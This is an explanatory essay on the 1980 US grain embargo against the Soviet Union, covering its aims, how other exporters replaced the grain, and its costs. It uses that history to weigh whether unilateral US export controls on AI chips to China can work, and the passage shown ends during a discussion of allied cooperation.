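# The 1980 Soviet grain embargo as a warning for unilateral AI chip controls

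## What was the 1980 grain embargo, and why was it lifted?

The 1980 grain embargo was a partial ban on American farm exports to the Soviet Union. President Jimmy Carter announced it on 4 January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. President Ronald Reagan ended it on 24 April 1981, while the troops were still there. The embargo blocked 17 million metric tons of grain, but other exporters sold the Soviet Union much of what the United States withheld. The episode became a standard example of a country refusing to sell something its customer can buy elsewhere.

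That is why the case comes up in arguments about AI chips, the processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best of these chips out of China. Sceptics expect a repeat of the embargo, in which China finds or builds other suppliers and American firms give up a market for nothing. Supporters reply that very few countries can make advanced chips, far fewer than grow corn.

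The chip controls date from 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and much of the machinery for making advanced chips. It also limited how Americans could help Chinese factories produce such chips. A year later it widened the rules to cover processors that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had modified to fall just under the original limits. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The US government has since changed its policy more than once on which chips China may buy.

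An export control is a government rule that forbids certain sales abroad or requires a licence for them. A control is unilateral if one country imposes it without matching controls by other suppliers, and multilateral if several supplier countries agree to act together. Foreign availability means that suppliers outside the control have comparable goods. If those suppliers sell what the controlling country withholds, their sales are called backfill. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain held by so few firms or countries that buyers have no ready alternative. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, so Washington can bar a factory in Taiwan from shipping a chip to China even if the chip never passes through the United States.

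### The 1975 grain agreement

Until the early 1970s, the Soviet Union bought little foreign grain. GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981), a review by Congress's audit agency, put average imports at 1.6 million tonnes a year between 1956/57 and 1970/71, excluding two very bad harvests. Soviet planners then decided to add more meat to the national diet, which required more grain for livestock. From 1971/72 to 1978/79, imports averaged 14.5 million tonnes a year, and the United States supplied 62 percent of them.

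In 1972 and again in 1975, Soviet agencies bought huge quantities of American grain without warning, and American food prices rose. President Gerald Ford's administration responded in 1975 by holding up further sales until the two governments had a long-term agreement. The agreement, signed on 20 October 1975, covered October 1976 to September 1981. GAO's *Long-Term Bilateral Grain Agreements With the Soviet Union and China* (1989) sets out the terms. The Soviet Union had to buy at least 6 million tonnes of American wheat and corn a year, in roughly equal parts. It could buy 2 million more without Washington's approval, unless American supplies ran short, but needed approval for anything above 8 million. In return, the United States promised not to use its export control powers against grain bought under the agreement, a promise that later shaped Carter's order.

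The agreement was meant to protect American shoppers from Soviet buying, but requiring approval for purchases above 8 million tonnes also gave Washington unintended leverage over Moscow. The Soviet harvest fell from 237 million tonnes in 1978 to 179 million in 1979, according to the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane (1980) in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*. On 3 October 1979 American officials approved purchases of up to 25 million tonnes for the coming agreement year, far more than the Soviet Union had bought in any earlier one.

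### Carter's order and its aims

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. Carter's National Security Council discussed the response on 2 January, and the administration was divided over whether to cut grain sales. Vice President Walter Mondale, a former senator from the farm state of Minnesota, wrote to Carter the next day to oppose a cut. He found "something particularly grubby about using food as a weapon", warned of the effect on crop prices and farm support, and pointed out that Carter had not used food against Iran, which was then holding American hostages. Mondale suggested that if Carter had to act on grain, he should cancel sales beyond those already contracted.

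In *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, Carter said that the United States would not deliver the 17 million tonnes of grain above the 8 million it was committed to sell. About 13 million of this was corn and 4 million wheat. Carter said the Soviet Union had "ordered" this grain, but by GAO's count Soviet buyers had contracted for only about 22 million of the 25 million tonnes they were allowed to buy, so about 3 million of the 17 million had not yet been ordered. He also halted licences for high technology, cut Soviet fishing rights in American waters and threatened a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

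The formal order followed on 7 January. In *Memorandums From the President on Shipments of Agricultural Commodities* (1980), Carter invoked the Export Administration Act of 1979, the main export control law of the time, and told the Commerce Department to keep licensing the 8 million tonnes. The ban also covered about 1.3 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal, along with meat, dairy products and animal feed. The United States had interrupted grain sales to the Soviet Union before, in 1974 and 1975. Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues (1983) point out in *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports*, a study for the US International Trade Commission, that it did so because it feared shortages at home. In January 1980, by contrast, American stocks were large and the motive was foreign policy.

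*Shipments of Agricultural Commodities to the Soviet Union*, the report Carter (1980) sent to Congress on 21 January, gives the fullest official account of the embargo's aims. The most concrete aim was to reduce Soviet meat production. If the Soviet Union found no substitutes, it would lose up to half of its projected grain imports for the fiscal year, on top of a harvest 48 million tonnes below plan. Farms would run short of feed and slaughter animals they could not keep, and in time meat production would fall below target. Carter also wanted to punish the Soviet Union for the invasion, and to show that it could not invade a neighbour and carry on business as usual.

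These aims have to be judged differently, the signal by whether the other side received it and the feed shortage by its effect on herds and meat supplies. It is less clear whether Carter also expected the embargo to get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan. Malcolm Toon, a former ambassador to Moscow, said in 1981 that this had never been the purpose. But Carter's officials had insisted that normal trade could not resume while the troops remained, so withdrawal was at least the stated condition for ending the ban.

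Carter's report also had to address foreign availability, and its assessment was optimistic. The United States had supplied 77.8 percent of Soviet grain imports in fiscal 1979, spare supplies elsewhere looked limited, and talks with other exporting governments pointed to "substantial cooperation". But the report acknowledged that officials would struggle to trace American grain resold through third countries, because grain is fungible (one load is as good as another).

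Carter had the Agriculture Department buy exporters' contracts for grain that could no longer be shipped to the Soviet Union, and take grain off the market to support prices. Regulators suspended trading in grain futures for two days while officials prepared the programme.

### The suppliers' meeting and the June loosening

Carter had told the country on 4 January that, after consulting the other main exporters, he was confident they would not replace the missing grain. At a meeting in Washington on 12 January, representatives of Canada, Australia and the European Community agreed not to "directly or indirectly replace" the 17 million tonnes. Argentina attended but refused to agree. By July, as Cochrane records, it had signed a five-year agreement to supply the Soviet Union with 4 million tonnes of corn and sorghum a year from 1981. According to a State Department record of a September meeting,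 Secretary of State Edmund Muskie was still urging the Argentine foreign minister to restrain grain shipments.

Even the promises Washington did get were loose. The cooperating governments agreed to hold their sales to "normal and historic" levels, but nobody defined those levels. *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981), a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted a tougher ban, gives the example of Canada. The Canadian government said that selling the Soviet Union 5 million tonnes a year would be consistent with its pledge, though Canada had sold that much in only one earlier year, 1972, when the Soviet crop failed.

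Carter's order also left the big American grain traders free to sell foreign grain to the Soviet Union through their subsidiaries abroad, which handled much of the Canadian, European and Argentine crop. The order covered American grain, including American grain re-exported from third countries, but not grain grown elsewhere. To close this gap, the administration reached an understanding in January that the subsidiaries would voluntarily refrain from selling non-American grain to the Soviet Union.

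That understanding lasted about five months. On 20 June 1980 the government announced that the subsidiaries could sell non-American grain to Soviet buyers. (Cochrane dates the change to 18 June, when officials told the companies.) Dale Hathaway, the under secretary of agriculture for international affairs, gave a Senate committee three reasons. The uncommitted grain from the 1979 world crop was already gone, so the restraint was no longer withholding much grain. The cooperating countries had their own limits in place. And those countries were complaining that the American-owned traders they relied on to ship their grain were not moving even the normal amounts.

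This makes some sense, because if Canada was going to sell its usual quantity anyway, the restraint only gave the business to other traders. The decision still came at a bad time politically. American farmers still could not sell their own grain to the Soviet Union beyond the 8 million tonnes, and now they watched American companies sell foreign grain there. The Heritage Foundation counted three House bills and one Senate bill to end the embargo, all introduced in reaction to the decision.

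### Farm politics and Reagan's decision

The public at first backed the embargo. Cochrane, writing from Minnesota, saw the mood in the Midwest turn in early spring, when grain prices slumped. He attributed the slump mainly to good weather and the prospect of bumper crops, but he also blamed clumsy government support programmes for souring farmers on the embargo. In August the National Governors Association voted down a resolution calling agricultural embargoes ineffective and costly, but Cochrane noted that this view had become conventional wisdom among Midwestern farm leaders and the regional press.

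Reagan, the Republican candidate for president, sided with the farmers and promised to end the embargo. By then the economics had moved in Carter's favour. In October 1980 the Christian Science Monitor reported, in *US embargo hits grain-shy Moscow just the way Carter hoped it would*, that grain prices were up, farm exports were heading for a record and a second poor Soviet harvest was adding to the pressure on Moscow. It is hard to say how much the embargo contributed to Carter's defeat that November, since he lost almost everywhere, including places that grew no wheat. But Reagan entered office committed to lifting it because of his campaign promise.

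Foreign policy controls under the 1979 act expired after a year unless the government renewed them, and the outgoing administration renewed the embargo in January 1981. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. extends embargo* called the renewal a "last gasp" gesture, because Reagan could undo it as soon as he took office on 20 January.

Reagan waited three months after taking office to lift the embargo. The Agriculture Department wanted normal trade back, while the State Department, under Alexander Haig, argued that lifting the ban would send Moscow the wrong signal. In the statement that ended the embargo on 24 April, Reagan (1981) said that he had waited until nobody could mistake the decision for weakness, and that farmers had been "unfairly singled out" to bear the burden of an ineffective policy.

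Many people took the decision for weakness anyway. Three weeks later, the Reuters correspondent Roy Gutman collected complaints from allies and officials in *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies*. NATO's secretary-general said publicly that the decision had weakened the American position. Japan's prime minister, who had supported the embargo, was baffled that Washington had not consulted him. The United States had asked for nothing in return, and a senior State Department official could explain the timing only by saying that Reagan was "bloodyminded" about a campaign pledge. The same official disputed the claim that the embargo had failed, though that claim had some support. Soviet conduct in Afghanistan had given Reagan no reason to relent. On this evidence, the pledge and the farm vote behind it look like the real reason for the decision.

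### The limits Congress set

Congress then made it harder for any president to impose a similar embargo. Under the Agriculture and Food Act of 1981, the government must compensate producers if it restricts farm exports to a country on national security or foreign policy grounds without also restricting other American exports there. This applies if the country took more than 3 percent of American export sales of the crop in the previous year. The agriculture secretary can pay producers the difference between the market price in the 60 days after the embargo and the full "parity" price, raise the price at which the government lends against the crop to parity, or combine the two. Parity is a statutory benchmark meant to restore farmers' purchasing power from an earlier period. GAO judged that the law made a selective farm embargo "an expensive and cumbersome proposition".

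The other limit, in force from 11 January 1983, protects existing contracts. Except during a war or a declared national emergency, a president may not block farm exports under a contract signed before an embargo is announced if the contract requires delivery within 270 days of the embargo's start. This is close to the fallback Mondale had offered Carter. The export contracts the government bought out in 1980 were all due for delivery by August of that year, well within 270 days, so a rule like this would have allowed those shipments outside an emergency.

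## Did the embargo hurt the Soviet Union or American farmers?

In *Lessons of the grain embargo*, the political scientist Robert Paarlberg (1980) argued that a food embargo works only if it succeeds in three places at once. At home, foreign policy officials must control how much food leaves the country and where it goes. Abroad, other governments and trading companies must neither pass on the embargoed food nor replace it with their own. In the target country, the loss of imports must be large enough, and of the right kind, to do the intended damage.

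Carter used government purchases to keep the support of exporters and many farmers for months, although the American Farm Bureau withdrew its support in April 1980. Paarlberg thought the embargo failed mainly because rival exporters supplied the Soviet Union instead. He also doubted that even a watertight embargo would have forced Soviet farms to slaughter their herds quickly, because they could have fed the animals from grain reserves.

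### How other exporters replaced the grain

The embargo changed where much of the grain went. The Soviet grain-buying agency began replacing American grain by offering more than the American price, and Argentina, which had abolished its Grain Board and left private companies free to sell, accepted. According to the Heritage Foundation, Argentina cut its usual exports to Italy, Spain, Japan, Chile and Peru and sold the Soviet Union nearly all the corn and sorghum it could spare. Argentina's usual customers still needed grain and American exporters had plenty to sell, so American sales to Spain, Italy and Japan rose sharply.

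Higher demand also helped American exporters find buyers. World demand for grain in 1979/80 was almost 10 million tonnes higher than the Agriculture Department had expected, and a drought in Mexico opened another market. In the year to June 1980 the United States exported a record 107.7 million tonnes of grain, 15.2 million more than the year before.

This reshuffling protected American farmers but strained the agreement with the other exporters. According to the CIA's *USSR* (1981), a declassified assessment, Washington had promised not to increase its sales in their traditional markets while they held back from the Soviet market. When Washington then signed a grain agreement with China, Canada and Australia regarded it as a breach of that promise.

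The table shows Soviet grain imports by supplier, in millions of tonnes. The July to June figures are Agriculture Department data published by the Heritage Foundation, and the October to September figures are from the CIA.

| Supplier | Shipped, July 1979 to June 1980 | Expected before the embargo, October 1979 to September 1980 | Shipped, October 1979 to September 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 5.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
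| Australia | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| European Community | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Others | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| United States | 15.3 | 25.9 | 8.4 |
| Total | 30.5 | 36.0 | 27.6 |

The embargo applied to the October to September year, so replacement by other suppliers should be measured over that period. The Agriculture Department estimated that the Soviet Union had planned to import 37 to 38 million tonnes and fell short by 8 to 9 million. If nobody had replaced the American grain, the shortfall would have been the full 17 million, so other suppliers replaced about half. The CIA started from a slightly lower estimate of Soviet plans and reached the same conclusion. About three quarters of the replacement grain came from Argentina, Canada and Australia, two of which had promised to cooperate with the embargo.

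From July 1979 to June 1980, the shortfall was only about 6 million tonnes. That figure makes the embargo look less effective than it was, because it includes the summer of 1979, when American grain was still moving freely, and leaves out the summer of 1980, when it was not.

The Heritage Foundation made this mistake when it argued that American loopholes had done the most to weaken the embargo, more than Argentina had. It cited the 15.3 million tonnes that the United States shipped in the year to June 1980, three times as much as Argentina. It said about 7 million of those tonnes were old orders that the administration let through after announcing the ban. The CIA instead traced the extra tonnage to shipments between July and September 1979, months before the invasion.

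The argument is partly right, because Carter did honour the 8 million tonnes promised under the 1975 agreement, which was almost as much grain as all the other exporters' replacement sales combined. Withholding it too would have hurt the Soviet Union more, at least in the first season, but the United States would have broken a written promise.

Rival exporters selling their own crops undermined the embargo far more than smuggling did. Paarlberg thought large amounts of American grain were reaching the Soviet Union through Eastern Europe, and Western European reports described the same thing. The CIA called those reports exaggerated and estimated that about half a million tonnes of American grain reached the Soviet Union through third countries, divided between Romania and ports in northern Europe.

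### What the Soviet Union lost

Carter's officials had said the embargo could cut the Soviet Union's projected grain imports by up to half. It actually cut them by a little under a quarter. The CIA calculated that the lost grain was about 8 percent of the grain available for animal feed, enough to produce 650,000 tonnes of pork. But the Soviet Union drew heavily on its stocks, so grain fed to livestock fell by only 2 percent.

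Soviet meat production fell 3 percent in 1980, to 15.1 million tonnes. Before the embargo, the CIA had expected no decline, so the embargo probably caused some of it. Herds were about as large at the end of the year as at the start, but the animals were thinner. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* reported in 1981 that average slaughter weights fell 5 percent for cattle and 8 percent for hogs between 1978 and 1980. That period includes the disastrous 1979 harvest, which would have left animals short of feed even without an embargo.

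A later Agriculture Department study, *Effects On The Ussr Of The 1980 U.S. Embargo On Agricultural Exports* (Zeimetz, 1987), found that the embargo had little short-term effect on Soviet feed and livestock, because the country could use its stocks and buy grain, oilseeds and animal products elsewhere. Soviet spending on imported meat rose from $844 million in 1979 to $1.4 billion in 1980. The CIA's figures are compatible with this finding. A 3 percent fall in meat output mattered in a country where shoppers already wanted more meat than they could find, but it was much less damage than Carter had intended.

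The Soviet Union also paid more for its grain. American intelligence officials estimated that it paid at least $1 billion more than American grain would have cost in 1979. That estimate looks high. The Heritage Foundation reported that Argentina received almost 25 cents above the American price, presumably per bushel, which is about $10 per tonne of corn. At that premium, the 19 million tonnes that the Soviet Union bought outside the United States in the embargo year would have cost less than $200 million extra. Higher freight costs and the general rise in grain prices may explain part of the gap between the two figures. Moscow had to pay the extra cost in hard currency, the foreign money it earned from exports and needed for Western technology.

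The embargo also caused shipping problems for the Soviet Union, which may be underrated. American grain travelled from deepwater ports in large bulk carriers. Argentine ports were shallower, so moving the same quantity took roughly twice as many ships, and the extra arrivals clogged Soviet harbours. The CIA estimated that this reduced Soviet port capacity by several million tonnes a year. Even if other exporters had offered more grain in 1979/80, the agency doubted that the Soviet Union could have unloaded much more.

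The second season was a better test of whether the embargo could work over time. Paarlberg, writing in 1980, believed that good weather had saved the Soviet herds and that a bad harvest would have forced deep cuts in them. The harvest then turned out badly, at about 189 million tonnes by the CIA's estimate, and stocks were already low. The Heritage Foundation thought this all but guaranteed success if Washington kept the embargo in place. It cited an Agriculture Department estimate that the Soviet Union could get at most 20 to 25 million tonnes from other countries. The CIA disagreed, because it expected port congestion to limit Soviet imports more than any shortage of sellers. It also expected that continuing the ban would have little further effect on livestock.

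The CIA was closer. The Soviet Union imported 34 million tonnes of grain in the year to June 1981, about 26 million of it from countries other than the United States, according to trade figures in the study by Lipovsky and colleagues. The embargo was in force for nearly ten months of that year. Once other exporters had time to plant more and arrange shipping, they could supply about as much grain as Soviet ports could handle.

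### What American farmers lost

The day after Carter announced the embargo, the Agriculture Department estimated that farm income and farm exports would each fall by about $3 billion in 1980 if the government did nothing. The government intervened heavily, and taxpayers bore most of the measurable cost.

The US government bought 202 undeliverable contracts from 13 exporters for about $2.6 billion, including $163 million for the storage and interest costs of delayed delivery. It resold the contracts between March and August 1980, about three quarters of the tonnage to the original exporters, and lost $475 million. It also bought 8.3 million tonnes of wheat and corn from farmers and grain elevators for about $978 million. Adding this to the $475 million loss would not give the cost of the embargo, because the government could later sell or use the grain it bought. Lipovsky and colleagues could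 not establish the net cost.

Farmers seem to have lost much less than they feared. The Heritage Foundation found that corn, wheat and soybean prices dipped for a few days, then returned to their earlier levels. Prices slumped again in the spring, largely because bumper crops were expected, but the slump ended when the American harvest fell short of expectations.

The Trade Commission's staff used monthly data on wheat, corn and soybeans to estimate the embargo's effect on the prices American farmers received and the total quantities the country exported. They ran 14 regressions, which estimate how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The embargo's effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them.

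The commissioners disagreed about how to interpret this. Paula Stern suggested that the government's support measures and the switch to other export markets had offset the short-term damage. Alfred Eckes, Veronica Haggart and Seeley Lodwick said the regressions had no bearing on the commission's findings. On average, the model left 46 percent of the variation in prices and volumes unexplained, and they thought it too uncertain to show that the embargo had done no harm.

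The three were right that failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none. But neither side said how large a loss the regressions could have missed, which is what matters. Still, even a rough model should have detected a catastrophe for farmers, and export volumes are consistent with the staff's result. Zulauf, Coppess and colleagues (2018), in *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*, calculated that the United States exported 20 percent more corn, 11 percent more soybeans and 25 percent more wheat in 1979 and 1980 than in the two years before.

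The regressions measured the combined effect of the ban and the government purchases and higher support prices meant to offset it, so this evidence does not show that an embargo is harmless to farmers without such compensation.

### The lost Soviet market

The stronger evidence of damage comes from the years after the embargo. The United States supplied 74 percent of Soviet grain imports in 1978/79 and only 19 percent in 1982/83, even though it had plenty of grain in stock. Over the same period Soviet imports more than doubled, from 15.1 to 32 million tonnes, so American farmers missed out on a growing market.

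The American share fell unevenly between those two years, dropping to 24 percent in 1980/81 and then recovering to 34 percent in 1981/82, the first full season after Reagan lifted the ban. The Soviet Union bought a record 45 million tonnes in 1981/82, so even this smaller share came to about 15 million tonnes, more than the United States had sold in 1978/79. American sales fell to about 6 million tonnes the following season. Zeimetz suggested that doubts about whether Washington would extend or renegotiate the grain agreement may have discouraged Soviet buyers in both of those seasons, and attributed the low share afterwards to other causes, including tougher competition among exporters. The starting point also exaggerates the fall somewhat, since the American share by calendar year had ranged between 45 and 69 percent from 1972 to 1979.

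American exporters had a simpler explanation: the embargo had given the United States a reputation as an unreliable supplier. Companies handling nearly 60 percent of American grain and soybean exports told the Trade Commission this, as did trade associations and farm groups. But they were describing what their customers thought, and they had an interest in discouraging another embargo. Paarlberg believed that grain producers exaggerated the harm to their export prospects and used those claims to seek federal help.

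Besides its deal with Argentina, Moscow signed agreements to buy at least 25 million tonnes of Canadian grain over five years, and corn and soybeans from Brazil. An Agriculture Department paper from about 1982, preserved in the CIA's *Impact of Trade Embargo with USSR on U.S. Economy*, estimated that rival exporters' bilateral agreements covered roughly 30 percent of the world grain trade after the embargo, sharply more than before. The Soviet Union still wanted American grain, and in 1983 it signed a new agreement with the United States that raised its minimum purchase from 6 to 9 million tonnes a year. To reduce the risk of losing that supply, its negotiators insisted on dropping a clause that had let Washington stop sales when American supplies were short.

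Earlier interruptions had not driven customers away for good. After the United States briefly banned soybean exports in 1973, Japan helped finance soybean processing in Brazil, but the American share of Japan's soybean imports still rose from 88 percent that year to 97 percent in 1982. The Soviet Union bought a larger share of its grain from the United States in 1979 than it had before the United States halted sales in 1974 and 1975. The 1980 embargo may have done more harm because it lasted longer and had nothing to do with shortages, so buyers could not predict the next one from the American harvest.

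### Why the long-run effect is hard to isolate

By the mid-1980s, American agriculture was in a deep slump, and many farmers blamed the embargo. *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986), from the USDA Economic Research Service, rejected that explanation and argued that worldwide recession, high interest rates and the value of the dollar were more likely causes.

Zulauf and colleagues revisited the question in 2018 with three more decades of data. American wheat exports peaked in 1981 and never came close to that level again, while corn exports had only once slightly exceeded their 1979 level. Over those decades the dollar had fallen as well as risen, the world economy had grown, and Congress had overhauled farm policy in 1985. They reasoned that if the dollar, the world economy and farm policy had been holding exports back, exports should have recovered, so perhaps the embargo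 and the earlier stoppages together had done more damage than the 1986 study suggested.

They posed this as a question, but their evidence is not enough to answer it. Exports can stay flat for almost forty years for many reasons, including the growth of farming in other countries. For example, the American share of world soybean exports began to fall after 1976, well before Carter's embargo, as South American production grew.

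The dollar especially complicates the question because it rose just as the embargo ended. Between 1979 and 1982 it gained 26 percent against the currencies of America's trading partners, while the Canadian dollar lost 12 percent on the same measure. This made American grain more expensive than Canadian grain for foreign buyers, whether or not they trusted the United States as a supplier. Recession also reduced what those buyers could afford.

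The effect of American support prices is even harder to separate from that of the embargo, because the embargo helped to raise them. The government lent farmers a set amount per bushel, called the loan rate, against their crop. Farmers who could not sell for more could hand over the grain instead of repaying, so market prices seldom fell below that rate. Four days after announcing the embargo, the administration raised the loan rate from $2.35 to $2.50 a bushel for wheat and from $2.00 to $2.10 for corn. These increases were small, but the rates were set in dollars and rose much further in other currencies as the dollar strengthened. Farmers abroad could undercut American grain and plant more under this "umbrella", as Zulauf and colleagues call it, until Congress cut the loan rates in 1985.

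An article in the agricultural economics magazine *Choices* called it a coincidence that Washington raised farm supports to offset the embargo just as governments around the world began to fight inflation. Some of the embargo's lasting harm to American exports may have come from these measures, which protected farmers in 1980. A study will therefore understate the embargo's effect if it treats high support prices as a separate cause of the slump, and overstate it if it blames the embargo for all of those high prices.

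## Can other suppliers replace American AI chips as they replaced grain?

The grain embargo supports an argument against chip controls that has three premises: other countries sell the good, they will not join the ban or will not stick to it, and the buyer can pay what they charge. If all three hold, the ban denies the buyer little, and the country that imposed it loses sales to other suppliers. In 1980 the premises held well enough for other exporters to replace about half of the withheld grain in the first season.

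Few writers on chips seem to make this argument explicitly. Wilse-Samson's *Historical Cases and Contemporary Applications*, from an online textbook, states it most plainly. It calls the embargo "the classic case of why unilateral commodity restrictions fail" and concludes that such a ban works only if every major supplier takes part. But it argues that restrictions on specialised technology work better, because few firms supply it and it is hard to copy, so it does not apply the lesson directly to chips.

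Canada and Australia promised not to replace the American grain and then sold more than expected. The textbook also says that they stayed out of the embargo, which is wrong. Their promises and later sales make the case more relevant to chips, because America's allies have made promises about chips too.

Another critic of the controls, the South African news site Daily Maverick (2025), compared them to American restrictions on encryption and satellites rather than to the grain embargo. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argued that the controls had only pushed China to build its own AI hardware. This worry differs from the one about grain because Kumar expects China to supply itself, while the Soviet Union turned to other sellers.

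### Who holds each stage of the supply chain

No third country is an obvious alternative supplier of finished AI chips, as Argentina was of grain. Nvidia's rival AMD is also American, and the leading alternative, Huawei, is Chinese. A company elsewhere that wanted to replace Nvidia in China would have to design a competitive chip and find a manufacturer, which would need machines and parts from a handful of firms.

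In a chip factory, a lithography machine uses light to project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength prints very fine features. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can partly match this by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and more expensive. The finished processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

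The table draws on another chapter of the textbook, Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, and on a 2026 report about Huawei by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

| Stage | Leading suppliers outside China | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Huawei |
| Advanced manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90 percent of the world total | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
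| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | None, and probably none until after 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT, about two generations behind |

The United States applies its export controls to the foreign firms in this table through the foreign direct product rule. The rule works because almost every chipmaker in the world relies on some American equipment or design software, according to the analyst Emily Kilcrease, cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). The United States has widened the rule over time. According to the research firm Rhodium Group's reading of the regulations, since December 2024 it has claimed control over some foreign chipmaking tools because they contain a single American chip.

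Carter had no such power over foreign grain sales. Argentine farmers could sell corn to Moscow without American permission, and even for the foreign subsidiaries of American grain traders, withholding sales was voluntary.

### How much Huawei can make

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature.

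But the 4 percent figure compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, while the grain figures measured replacement against what the Soviet Union had planned to buy. The equivalent for chips would be what Chinese firms would have bought from Nvidia without controls, which nobody knows. As a rough guide, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, and Washington has licensed sales to China case by case since December 2025, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Huawei's entire output for the year would replace a little under a third of those chips, which is much more than 4 percent but less than the half that other exporters replaced in the case of grain.

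Huawei has also relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 still depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that the stockpile will run out this year. The Soviet Union similarly used its grain reserves to help cover the loss of imports in 1980.

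The move to Chinese factories has already hurt chip performance. Epoch rates the 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, so the newer 950 is weaker on this measure. Huawei shrank the processor dies in the 950, probably because SMIC would have produced too many defective large ones.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and sales data to work out which chips probably fill it. They estimated its computing capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

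Still, Huawei's chips are good enough for serious commercial use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. According to DeepSeek's own figures, reported in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the model typically starts answering in 277 milliseconds with inputs averaging almost 100,000 tokens (word fragments), although the system had already stored 97 percent of that input from earlier requests. DeepSeek says the chips now handle large-scale user traffic. Training a leading model is harder, since it takes tens of thousands of chips working together.

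Huawei's more immediate problem is production volume. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company could not spare chips for foreign customers.

The ability to pay matters less for chips than it did for grain. Epoch assumes that the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. The 950 is so much slower that a Chinese buyer who uses it pays roughly 3.4 times as much for the same amount of computation. China can afford that, much as the Soviet Union could afford Argentina's premium. But China cannot buy an EUV lithography machine at any price while ASML is barred from selling it one.

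### Chipmaking machines and the parallel with Argentina

The best evidence of other suppliers replacing American exports concerns chipmaking machines. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, wafers and equipment from the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Their data run from January 2017 to August 2024 and cover four rounds of US controls, the first in June 2020 and the last in November 2023.

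The method compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled chip products to China. The first comparison accounts for any worldwide boom in equipment sales and the second for any general slump in trade with China, so neither should distort the result.

After the controls, equipment exports to China from non-American suppliers rose by an average of 66 percent relative to these benchmarks, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the EU, 94 percent for Singapore and 65 percent for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports fell 38 percent and its chip exports fell 26 percent, which the paper attributes to its close ties with the American chip industry. Chip exports from the non-American suppliers as a group did not change significantly.

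The rise in European and Japanese equipment exports to China is the closest parallel in the chip trade to Argentina's corn sales, but it is a loose one. American chip exports to China fell by about 22 percent on Bonnet and colleagues' preferred estimate, but American equipment exports showed no significant fall, so it is not clear that the Europeans and Japanese were filling a gap. Chinese firms may have been buying every machine they could get, because the state was paying for new factories and buyers had good reason to expect Dutch and Japanese controls, which came during 2023. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for shifts in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, their estimate of the increase fell from 66 percent to about 37 percent, which is still large.

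Trade statistics also combine old and advanced machines. Chinese customers who could not buy EUV machines reportedly bought the DUV models that were still on sale. A DUV machine is a poor substitute for an EUV one, whereas Argentine corn fed Soviet pigs as well as American corn did. But corn can be used only once, while a DUV machine can make chips for years. SMIC used DUV machines to make the 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's Mate 60 phone in 2023, an advance that shocked officials in Washington.

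### Whether allies will keep cooperating

The Dutch government agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of ASML's most advanced DUV machines, and Japan announced export controls on 23 kinds of equipment that March. Both countries still allowed sales of less advanced machines. South Korean firms cut their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, but as of 2025 the country had not passed its own export control law. The United States in turn gave Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their factories in China.

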